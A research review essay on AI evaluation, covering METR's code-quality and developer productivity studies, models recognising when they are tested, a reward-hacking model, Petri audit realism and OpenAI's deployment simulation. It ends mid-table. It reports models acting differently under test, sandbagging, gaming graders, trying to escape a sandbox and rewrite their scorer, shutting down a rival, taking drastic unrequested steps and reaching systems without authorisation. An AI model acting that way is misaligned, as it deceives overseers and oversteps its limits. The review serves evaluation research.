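METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has twice compared automatic scoring of code with human review. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the solutions, and none was ready to merge (add to the project).

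The finding that none of the 15 solutions was ready to merge is weaker evidence of a gap than it seems, because eleven of them had already failed the automatic tests. Only the other four help show whether passing code is usable. Even if half of all passing solutions were ready to merge, a sample of four would contain none about 6% of the time.

The reviewers found that all four passing solutions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. Only one had a fault in its core function. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a passing solution, about a third of the time the projects' own developers had taken to do a task from scratch. So the passing code could well have saved someone time, even though none of it was finished.

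METR (2026) published a larger study in March, this time with maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 code changes that five models had written to solve problems from SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, all of which the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written the code.

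The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions. Reviewers disagree and standards change, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. The models' average acceptance rate was about 35 percentage points below their average on the automatic tests before this adjustment, and about 24 points below after it. Even on the adjusted figures, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests.

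The adjustment adds uncertainty that METR's intervals leave out. With only 47 human solutions, the true human acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. A model with a raw rate of 34% would then have an adjusted rate between 42% and 62%. Dividing by the human rate also assumes that maintainers reject good code from models as often as good code from people.

To check whether the tests rejected good solutions, METR had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed them. METR found wrongly rejected code on 1 of 27 problems.

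Some of the maintainers' objections were about style or the project's conventions. Others were more serious, such as code that broke something else or didn't solve the problem. Maintainers accepted hardly more of Claude 4 Opus's solutions than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of the rejected ones failed only on code quality rather than on the tests. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was considerably worse than the Anthropic models'.

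METR does not regard the gap as a fixed limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer usually revises a change after review. Better instructions might also remove many of the style problems. But the study gives reason to doubt that an agent scoring 60% on SWE-bench Verified can resolve 60% of real problems without help.

### Experienced developers with and without AI

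Reviewing finished code doesn't show whether AI saves its users time. A developer may find a rough draft useful, or may spend longer repairing it than writing the code would have taken. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial for METR that measured the time directly.

Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, chance then decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with AI features, using Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The effect is the relative change in completion time:

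$$S=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI disallowed}]}-1$$

A value of −0.5 would mean that tasks took half as long. The estimate was +0.19, with a 95% interval from +0.02 to +0.39, so tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The raw difference was 34%, but the analysis corrects for the tasks with AI happening to be somewhat harder, according to the developers' forecasts.

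The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the study, they still thought it had cut their time by 20%. Economists had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine-learning experts had predicted 38%. A company that surveyed these developers would have concluded that the tools saved time.

Screen recordings show that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and spent time instead on prompting, waiting for replies and reviewing them. They accepted less than 44% of what the AI produced. Becker and colleagues also think the slowdown came partly from the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, the size of the projects, and unwritten conventions that the AI didn't know about.

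METR's earlier review of agents' code helps explain the result, since its 18 tasks came from this same trial. The tasks had taken people 78 minutes on average, and METR estimated that the agent's solutions, including those that failed the tests, would need 42 minutes of repair. Using the agent would therefore save time only if giving instructions, waiting and reading unfamiliar code took less than 36 minutes. This calculation is only illustrative, because the developers in the trial worked back and forth with the AI rather than just repairing finished attempts.

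Two features of the trial limit how widely its result applies. The participants were experts working on mature projects with high standards, and Becker and colleagues say that people working on small new projects or in unfamiliar code might well save a lot of time. The trial also used tools from early 2025.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported the results in February (METR, 2026). For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval −38% to +9%). For the 47 new developers, they took an estimated 4% less (−15% to +9%). The estimate for the original group therefore changed from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speed-up, although both intervals are wide. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI coding, incorrectly describes that estimate as essentially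 unchanged.

METR doesn't trust these estimates, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the condition without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

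When developers withhold tasks that AI would speed up, the measured time saving can be too low. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take 100 minutes without AI. AI halves the time for 40 of them and makes no difference to the other 60, so it saves 20% overall. If the developer withholds 20 of the 40 tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving on the remaining 80 is only 12.5%.

Developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they often worked on something else while an agent ran. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the estimates. It also thinks AI likely helped developers more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much more.

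### Newer models and more practised users

All of these trials are now old, which is the best argument against relying on them. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and the newest model the maintainers reviewed was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Users also learn which jobs to give an AI and how to check its work. Better benchmark scores have also come with some real improvement. In METR's maintainer study, the acceptance rate rose along with the test scores. It seemed to rise about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the scores, but that difference shrinks to about 4 points, and is no longer statistically significant, when the comparison includes only models that led the field at release.

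The evidence that practice helps is weaker. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement during developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. The developers who returned for METR's second trial did better, but they had newer tools as well as more experience.

Newer models seem to help people more. In a pilot published in November, METR randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models and gave them all the same task, making a training script run faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

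The design avoids the main problem of the earlier trial because nobody has to give up AI, but it only compares one model with another, not with working without AI. The task also has an unusually clear measure of success, since anyone can time a script, while judging whether code is easy to maintain takes a skilled reviewer.

The same limitation affects the largest claim about real work. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that, by October 2026, the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers a speedup of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speedup to the use of AI in the company's research. If that is right, models that do better on tests have also made professional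 researchers much more productive.

But METR measured Anthropic's progress with an index of benchmark results, which covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates, saying that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, which seems right given the developers' misjudgement in the 2025 trial.

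Field data on finished software suggest that much of the gain disappears on the way to users. Researchers from MIT and the Wharton School examined records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* gives the results for agents that write code alongside the developer:

| Measure of output | Increase |
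|---|---|
| Lines of code | 741% |
| Proposed changes to a project | 65% |
| Software releases | 20% |

The researchers attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks in the later stages of the work. This is consistent with the figures, since a person still has to review, test and approve what the agent writes. But the same figures could also mean that much of the extra code isn't worth having. Each proposed change now contains about five times as many lines as before, and longer changes take longer to review even if they do no more.

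Telemetry from the software company Faros AI, covering 22,000 developers, suggests that quality is part of the problem. *Vibe Coding* reports that individual developers' gains had continued up to May 2026, but that review time, bugs per developer and incidents per proposed change had all grown several times faster than those gains.

Models and users have improved enough that the 19% slowdown is no longer a reliable figure for today's tools. The size of the benefit still depends heavily on whether one measures code written or software released. A 20% rise in releases is a real gain, and it may understate the benefit if each release now contains more. But a company that judged its agents by the amount of code they wrote would expect several times as much finished software, and would probably hire too few reviewers.

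## When the model can tell it is being tested

A language model can react to being tested, as well as to changes in the questions, tools or users. Test scenarios tend to contain clues, such as those OpenAI lists: inconsistent tool replies, made-up data, and obstacles that seem designed to test a particular behaviour. If a model acts on such clues, its results show only how it behaves in tests.

Recognising the test is the biggest problem when the test measures what a model chooses to do rather than what it can do. A model that can't solve an equation will fail whether or not it recognises the test, so the main worry in capability tests is deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. But an agent that finds a note telling it not to delete some files can follow the note or ignore it, and its decision may change if it thinks a researcher planted the note.

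### How recognition distorts a result

Suppose a model takes its situation for a test in a share $a$ of runs. It misbehaves at a rate $m_T$ in those runs and $m_R$ in the others, so its overall rate is

$$m=a\,m_T+(1-a)\,m_R$$

If $m_T$ and $m_R$ are the same in testing as in deployment, the test result differs from the rate in use by

$$m_{\text{test}}-m_{\text{use}}=(a_{\text{test}}-a_{\text{use}})(m_T-m_R)$$

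The difference disappears if the model suspects a test equally often in both settings, or if its suspicion doesn't affect its behaviour. So evaluators can try to make tests harder to recognise, and developers can try to train models that act the same whether or not they suspect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by cheema (2026) on the forum LessWrong, calls this consistency evaluation invariance. Anthropic encourages it in the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave.

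Better test recognition can also make a new model seem to misbehave less than its predecessor when their behaviour in deployment is the same. In a hypothetical example, two generations of a model both misbehave in 2% of runs when they suspect a test and in 10% otherwise, and both mistake real work for a test 5% of the time. The older model recognises 30% of test runs and the newer one 80%. Measured misbehaviour falls from 7.6% to 3.6%, but the rate in deployment is 9.6% for both.

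### Three ways to measure recognition

The most direct method is to show a model some transcripts and ask which ones come from tests. The best-known early measurement of this kind is by Needham and colleagues (2025), and The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* gives the results. The researchers collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, split evenly between tests and real use and between chats and agent tasks. They scored nine models on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1:

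| | Agent tasks | Chats |
|---|---|---|
| Best models | 0.95 | 0.71 to 0.77 |
| Two human reviewers | 0.996 | 0.81 |

Some models showed that they recognized a test by naming the benchmark that a transcript came from. Others pointed to formatting or artificial-looking web pages. Models could often identify a test's purpose, too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered whether a test was about safety or capability 93% of the time when the prompt stated that it was a test, and 84% of the time without that hint.

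All nine models guessed "test" too often. This matters little when half of the transcripts are tests, but it makes some results hard to interpret. In one AISI test, researchers wrote the start of an act of sabotage for the model to continue. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026), every model, when asked, classed 100% of those transcripts as tests. A model that calls everything a test would get the same score, so the figure is informative only alongside the models' answers about real transcripts.

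Asking a model whether it is being tested also prompts it to consider a question that may not come up during a task, even when the task contains every clue needed to answer it. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the ability to tell tests from deployment when asked as closer to an upper bound on recognition.

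An evaluator can instead count how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it might be in a test, either in its reply or in its written reasoning. This gives a lower bound on how often the model recognises tests, because it can recognise one without mentioning it. Such remarks used to be rare. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an early experiment in which a model made them in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. OpenAI's later o3 model made them noticeably more often.

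The two bounds can be very far apart. In the simulated scenarios that Ahlqvist and colleagues built, GPT-5.5's transcripts hardly ever included a remark that it was being tested. But when shown a simulated transcript and a real one, the model picked the real one as more realistic 99% of the time. Some of this gap may be an artefact, since GPT-5.5's transcripts don't always include its reasoning, and the judges could only count remarks they could read.

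The third measure is how often a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, call this metagaming. Metagaming overlaps with recognising a test but is broader. OpenAI's alignment blog gives the example of a model that follows a user's instructions because a monitor might catch a violation, which can also happen in real use. The model may also be wrong about how it will be graded. Like the measure based on unprompted remarks, this one misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down. Metagaming does no harm in itself, according to a passage quoted in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, but a model can't get around monitoring without it.

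Anthropic has tried reading a model's internal states to avoid depending on what the model writes. According to cheema, an investigator with tools for this reviewed each transcript from an automated set of tests, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the model's awareness of a test with a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level on 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema fairly objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about which way awareness pushed those choices, or how far. In terms of the formula above, the 43% suggests that $m_T$ and $m_R$ differ, but correcting a test result also requires knowing which is larger.

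Evaluation awareness also seems to be increasing in OpenAI's models. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra.

### Worse in the test than in use

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found at OpenAI that models behaved worse when they knew they were being watched, contrary to what one might expect. They studied agents that encounter a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task and have to decide what to do. They compared each model's success rate in the test with its success rate in real situations that called for a comparable decision.

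Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a comparison between a test of whether agents respect warnings and real situations from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. All six models did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, they mentioned being evaluated in their written reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

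Success depended heavily on what the models thought the test was about:

| Objective that the model inferred | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Respecting warnings (correct) | 61.3% |
| Resisting injected instructions (the opposite) | 22.8% |
| All attempts | 46.1% |

Injected instructions are commands that an attacker hides in a web page or file to hijack an agent. A genuine warning in a file that tells the agent to stop can look like one of these, so an agent watching for them has a reason to ignore it. Some of the failures may therefore have come from agents that were trying to behave safely but misjudged which danger the test was about.

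The table alone doesn't show that the inference caused the behaviour. An agent that had already decided to heed the warning might be more likely to write that the test was about warnings. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the agents. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Success rose substantially when they were told the correct objective and fell substantially when they were told an incorrect one.

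These interventions are good evidence that a stated objective can change behaviour, but weaker evidence of what caused the original gap. Telling an agent that a test is about respecting warnings comes close to telling it to respect them. An agent that infers the objective, and is less sure of it, might react less strongly.

The result for the plain statement is also uncertain, because most of the agents already suspected a test. Only the 16% to 43% of attempts in which the agent voiced no suspicion could have changed much. If recognizing a test lowered success by 37 points, about the size of the largest gap, making the agents aware in those attempts would lower the overall success rate by only 6 to 16 points, which a small experiment could miss.

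Wrong guesses about the objective probably don't fully explain the gaps either. If every attempt had succeeded as often as those that inferred the right objective, overall success would have risen from 46.1% to 61.3%. That rise of about 15 points would be enough to close the smallest of the six gaps but less than half of the largest. But individual models may differ from these overall figures, and Hsu and Arnesen found the largest gaps in the models that most often stated an incorrect objective.

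They caution that the test and real cases are only approximately matched and that six models are too few for firm conclusions. The matching seems the more serious weakness. As with the rebuilt ImageNet, small differences in how researchers choose the cases can change the scores a lot. If real warnings in Codex are usually clearer than the test's, or if the agent gives up less by obeying them, models would do better in real use even if they never recognised a test.

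OpenAI drew on the study in December 2026, when it described how it measures alignment, meaning whether its models behave as intended. According to OpenAI, models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was still somewhat useful for comparing models. *Accuracy on the Line* found a similar pattern. But with six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and OpenAI describes only a tendency.

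In the same post, OpenAI describes three sources of evidence on alignment. Fixed tests track known problems from one model to the next. Monitoring training and real work covers a wider range of situations, but it can miss misbehaviour, and changes in users and tasks make models harder to compare. Auditing agents use a large computing budget to alter scenarios repeatedly in search of a failure.

Recognition is a particular problem for the fixed tests because scenarios that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. OpenAI therefore has to keep making the scenarios more realistic. But once a test changes, new results can't be compared exactly with those of older models unless someone also runs the older models on the new version.

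### Recognition in a safety argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm, but lists as a limitation of this argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic had found that its models sometimes recognised tests and changed their behaviour. The company concludes that such recognition could make behavioural tests weaker evidence about alignment, and admits that its measures of recognition are imperfect.

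Anthropic is also concerned about deceptive models. A model could deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, either because a person told it to or on its own. If its goals conflicted with its developer's, a weak result might improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. Models may also understand that monitoring better than researchers think, which would make gaps in it easier to exploit.

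One response is to combine several lines of argument. Anthropic, for instance, claims that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It bases this claim on its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, the particular training its current models received, and its alignment assessment. Each of these four arguments alone supports only the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

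Four moderate arguments can together justify a stronger conclusion if they would fail for different reasons. But some of these may fail for the same reason, that the model recognised that it was being tested. The alignment assessment relies on behavioural tests, and some of what Anthropic knows about its earlier models presumably came from tests as well. The arguments about training may be less affected by this problem, unless Anthropic judged the results of training with tests that the models could recognise.

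Alarming test results need the same caution as reassuring ones. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in this report, and ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* attributes the change to how models behaved in deliberately extreme tests. In one, several agents competed for resources and Mythos 5 shut down a rival. A model might do that more readily in a scenario it takes for an exercise, much as OpenAI's models ignored more warnings in the test than in real use. Raising the rating still seems sensible, because models might instead hide their worst behaviour from testers, which would make the true risk higher.

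### Misbehaviour that appears under grading

An experiment at Anthropic shows how a model could come to behave differently in tests. Developers train models partly on automatically graded tasks, and some have faults that let a model score well by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. Qi and colleagues (August 2026) trained a version of Claude on the worst such tasks they could find, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*.

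The resulting model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, hacked and cheated on graded tasks. On alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it did no worse than ordinary Opus. It refused to help a user with a terrorist plot and refused to escape to the open internet when someone urged it to. But the researchers could get it to do such things by adding a prompt telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

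ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* describes what appears to be the same experiment. Anthropic used 80 of its real training tasks, chosen because a model had hacked them or could have. In simulations, the trained model tried to break out of its isolated environment, attack other organisations' systems and rewrite the function that scored it. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models showed comparable behaviour.

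The training was extreme, so the results are better evidence of what can happen than of how ordinary models behave. But the faults it relied on are fairly common. When Anthropic reviewed the tasks it was using in April 2026, it found reward hacking, broken tasks or configuration errors in more than 10% of them.

For a model like Hacker Opus, a test that looks graded would overstate misbehaviour in ordinary conversation. The same test might be accurate for other work, since many real jobs also look graded. For example, a programming agent that must get a customer's code to pass automatic checks can see exactly how its work will be graded. An evaluator who removed every sign of grading to make a test seem realistic could therefore miss misbehaviour that a customer would encounter. It would be better to run each scenario with and without a visible grader, then consider which results apply to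 the kind of work the agent will do.

### Petri and critique refinement

Many alignment tests now use Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one model, the auditor, runs a test scenario for another, the target. The auditor starts from a short seed instruction, such as to give the target a chance to copy itself out of its environment. It then writes the messages the target receives and makes up a result whenever the target uses a tool. Afterwards, a judge model scores the transcript for misbehaviour.

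Models find these audits easy to spot. In a study by Kissane and colleagues, which Ahlqvist and colleagues cite, models ranked Petri audits as less realistic than real transcripts in 95% of pairs. Ahlqvist and colleagues developed two ways to make the audits more convincing. Their first technique, critique refinement, improves each of the auditor's actions before the target sees it:

1. The auditor drafts its next action, such as a message from a user or the output of a tool.
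2. A copy of the target model reads the conversation and the draft, then suggests how to make them look more like real use.
3. The auditor revises the draft.
4. Another copy of the target compares the two versions and keeps the one that looks more like real use.

In the main experiment, the auditor ran steps 2 to 4 twice for each of four drafts, and a knockout tournament then chose among the four winners. Each action took about 30 model calls in total.

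Ahlqvist and colleagues measured the effect with the realism win rate, the share of paired comparisons in which a judge model ranks a test transcript as more realistic than a deployment transcript. The judge was again a copy of the target. A rate of 50% would mean the judge can't tell the two apart, while a rate of 10% means it picks the deployment transcript nine times out of ten.

| Target | Ordinary Petri | With critique refinement |
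|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The improvement is considerable on Sonnet 4.6, but Opus 4.8 could still identify the real transcript 93% of the time. The figures may flatter the technique slightly, because copies of one model suggested the changes, chose between the versions and judged the final transcript. An audit tuned to that model's idea of realism could look less convincing to another judge. However, the targets also remarked on being tested less often, according to judges from two other models, so the improvement isn't just a matter of the target's taste. (For GPT-5.5 the drop was unclear, because it made so few remarks to begin with.)

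A high win rate doesn't guarantee that a model will take an audit for real work. In a separate experiment with a longer version of the technique, the small model Haiku 4.5 ranked even ordinary audits above real transcripts in 66% of pairs, and refinement raised that to 83%. Haiku was evidently looking for the wrong signs, and it still voiced some suspicion during the ordinary audits.

### Running the target in a real product

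The second technique, DISH (Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness), runs the target inside a real programming product, such as Claude Code, and intercepts the messages between the two. Ordinarily the auditor has to invent the software around the target. With DISH, the target receives the same standing instructions, tool descriptions and automatic reminders as it would with a customer, while the auditor still controls the scenario.

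Ahlqvist and colleagues tested DISH on 12 programming scenarios and 12 rewordings of them. The win rate rose for all five targets, but only the increases for Sonnet 4.6 (from 9% to 21%) and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. On Opus 4.8, it rose only from 2% to 3%. DISH didn't reduce unprompted remarks about testing. Combining it with critique refinement gave the highest win rate on every target.

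A scenario can be unrealistic because the simulation is poor or because its events are improbable, and better software fixes only the simulation. Few programmers ask an agent to sabotage a competitor, so even a perfectly simulated request to do so would look suspicious. To separate the two causes, the researchers started audits with the opening messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared each audit with the original session. Although the tasks were ordinary, neither technique alone reached a win rate of 20% on Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. The simulation itself must therefore contain many clues.

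### Realism against focus

Refinement also tends to pull an audit away from what it was supposed to test. The scenarios most likely to provoke misbehaviour are often the least plausible, so a suggestion that makes a scenario more natural may also make it a weaker test. Judges scored from 0 to 1 how closely the audits followed their seed instructions. The score fell modestly for three of the targets, but from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5.

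GPT-5.5's larger fall seems to come from the advice it gave as critic. It kept the audit's purpose in mind in only about 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. When Opus 4.8 took over as critic, the audits of GPT-5.5 returned to their subject, though the researchers checked this on only ten scenarios. The realism gains also remained in the audits that stayed close to their instructions, so drifting off the subject doesn't explain them.

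The more realistic audits found different misbehaviour. Overall scores for worrying behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and fell for GPT-5.5. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 got its bad scores mostly for drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It took these steps when it had found evidence of wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stand down, and had no one else to turn to. Refinement removed that combination of circumstances, and GPT-5.5 then raised its concerns through normal channels. Sonnet 4.6 had refused openly harmful requests but went along with some harmful ones that were part of routine work, often after noting the problem in its reasoning.

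These changes can't be attributed to the model's reduced recognition of tests alone, because the scenarios had also changed. Sonnet 4.6 may have complied more because it was less suspicious, or because a gradual, polite request is harder to refuse. The same problem affects a study of Gemini agents by Lindner and colleagues, which Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite. Measured sabotage fell almost to zero when the researchers made the environments more realistic, but they had also removed some of the nudges to misbehave.

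Ahlqvist and colleagues gave the ordinary auditor up to 235 turns instead of 30, at roughly the cost of refinement, and let it backtrack and try different approaches. The worst behaviour it found was worse than what the refined audits typically found. But even its most realistic attempts on Sonnet 4.6 had a win rate of only 18%, compared with 28% for refinement on the same scenarios. The extra turns are better for finding out whether a model can be provoked into misbehaving at all. Refinement is more useful for judging how the model would behave in ordinary work, as long as somebody checks that the audit still tests the intended behaviour.

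Testing agents on real systems would leave no simulation for them to detect, but it is risky. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that agents under test reached real computer systems without authorisation in 2026. Recorded conversations offer some of the same realism at less risk. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports that when OpenAI had models continue real conversations, the models thought they were being tested about as rarely as they did in live traffic, although simulated tool responses can still reveal the test.

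## Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

Deployment simulation uses recorded conversations to forecast how an unreleased model will behave after release. A developer takes conversations that people had with the current model, removes the model's last reply, and has the new model write its own. If 20 in 100,000 of the new replies contain harassment, the developer forecasts the same rate for the released model. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026), Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI described the method and tested it on the company's own launches.

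Most safety tests can't forecast how often a model will fail in deployment, because their prompts are chosen to provoke failures. A model that fails on 10% of the hardest prompts might fail on one ordinary prompt in a thousand or one in a million.

### The procedure

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
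2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grader for each kind (here, a set of instructions for a model that labels replies). The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

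The random draw gives the test the same mix of inputs as recent use, so nobody has to reweight the results afterwards.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 as four separate deployments. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Most involve harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the rest involve dishonest or evasive conduct, such as inventing search results.

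The team tested only its GPT-5.4 forecasts blind, because it simulated the earlier launches after they had happened. It registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made its main forecasts without seeing the results, but not entirely before release.

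### More or less common?

A developer may first want to know whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. When the real rate of a kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%). Testing with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, predicted it correctly in 7 of 13 (54%). Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation was right for 84% of such changes.

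Three of the six misses by the Challenging Prompts were ties. Neither the old model nor the new one produced any unsafe replies to the extremism prompts, so the test showed no direction of change. Without those three cases, the simulation scores 9 of 10 and the prompts score 7 of 10. Counting the ties as misses is fair, because a test that every model passes cannot help compare them. But harder extremism prompts might have narrowed the gap.

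Nine of the 13 cases come from the retrospective launches, although the forum version of *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* attributes the 92% to the GPT-5.4 study. Some of the successes also involve very small differences. For GPT-5.4, the simulated rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000 replies, an increase of one flagged reply per 200,000.

Another problem is that the researchers picked these cases by what happened after release, which a developer can't know in advance. A more useful measure is how often a large simulated change correctly predicts the direction of the real one. In a rough count from the published rates for harmful content, the simulated rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 cases over the three launches, and the real rate moved the same way in 10 of them. By that count, a large simulated change is a useful warning.

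### Why "no change" was hard to beat

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The researchers measure the error as a factor, so that forecasts twice as high and half as high as the real rate count equally:

$$\text{error}=\max\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{forecast}}}{r_{\text{real}}},\frac{r_{\text{real}}}{r_{\text{forecast}}}\right)$$

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 7 per 100,000.

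Forecast and real rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are over 100 times as common as others and tend to stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecasts and outcomes. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 gives about 0.87, with a median error also of about 1.5.

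That assumption was one of the two baselines in the registered tests, and the simulation did not beat it (p = 0.66). This is compatible with the simulation's good results on direction. A forecast of no change is almost right when a rate hardly changes, so any flaw in the simulation makes its forecast worse by comparison. But the no-change forecast is off by a factor of at least 1.5 when the rate changes by that much. The simulation was more accurate than the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour with changes this large, but for only 3 of the other 9.

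The scoring rule also gives the common kinds of misbehaviour much more weight. It penalises a forecast for making the observed counts improbable. For a rare event with real rate $\theta$, a forecast of $p$ loses roughly

$$\theta\ln\frac{\theta}{p}-\theta+p$$

more per reply than a perfect forecast would. Being wrong by a given factor therefore costs 100 times as much at a rate of 200 per 100,000 as at a rate of 2. Three categories largely decided the result:

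| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate | Simulation's loss minus that of "no change" (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | +9.96 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | +5.70 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −9.74 |
| The other 17 | | | | +0.54 |

The rates are per 100,000 replies, and a positive number in the last column means that the simulation did worse. The simulation predicted the tripling in lies about tools almost exactly, but it also predicted a large fall in fabricated facts, and that error outweighed the gain. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a later model, reports that the grader for fabricated facts is relatively imprecise. The simulation would come out ahead without that category, but excluding its worst result after seeing it would prove little.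 Because the test has 20 categories and three of them carry so much weight, it can't show which forecast is better in general.

The other rival was a set of rates estimated from the Challenging Prompts. For each kind of harmful content, the team fitted a line relating test scores to real rates, using only three earlier models. The outcome depended on which version of the forecasts the team scored:

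| Version | p-value against "no change" | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
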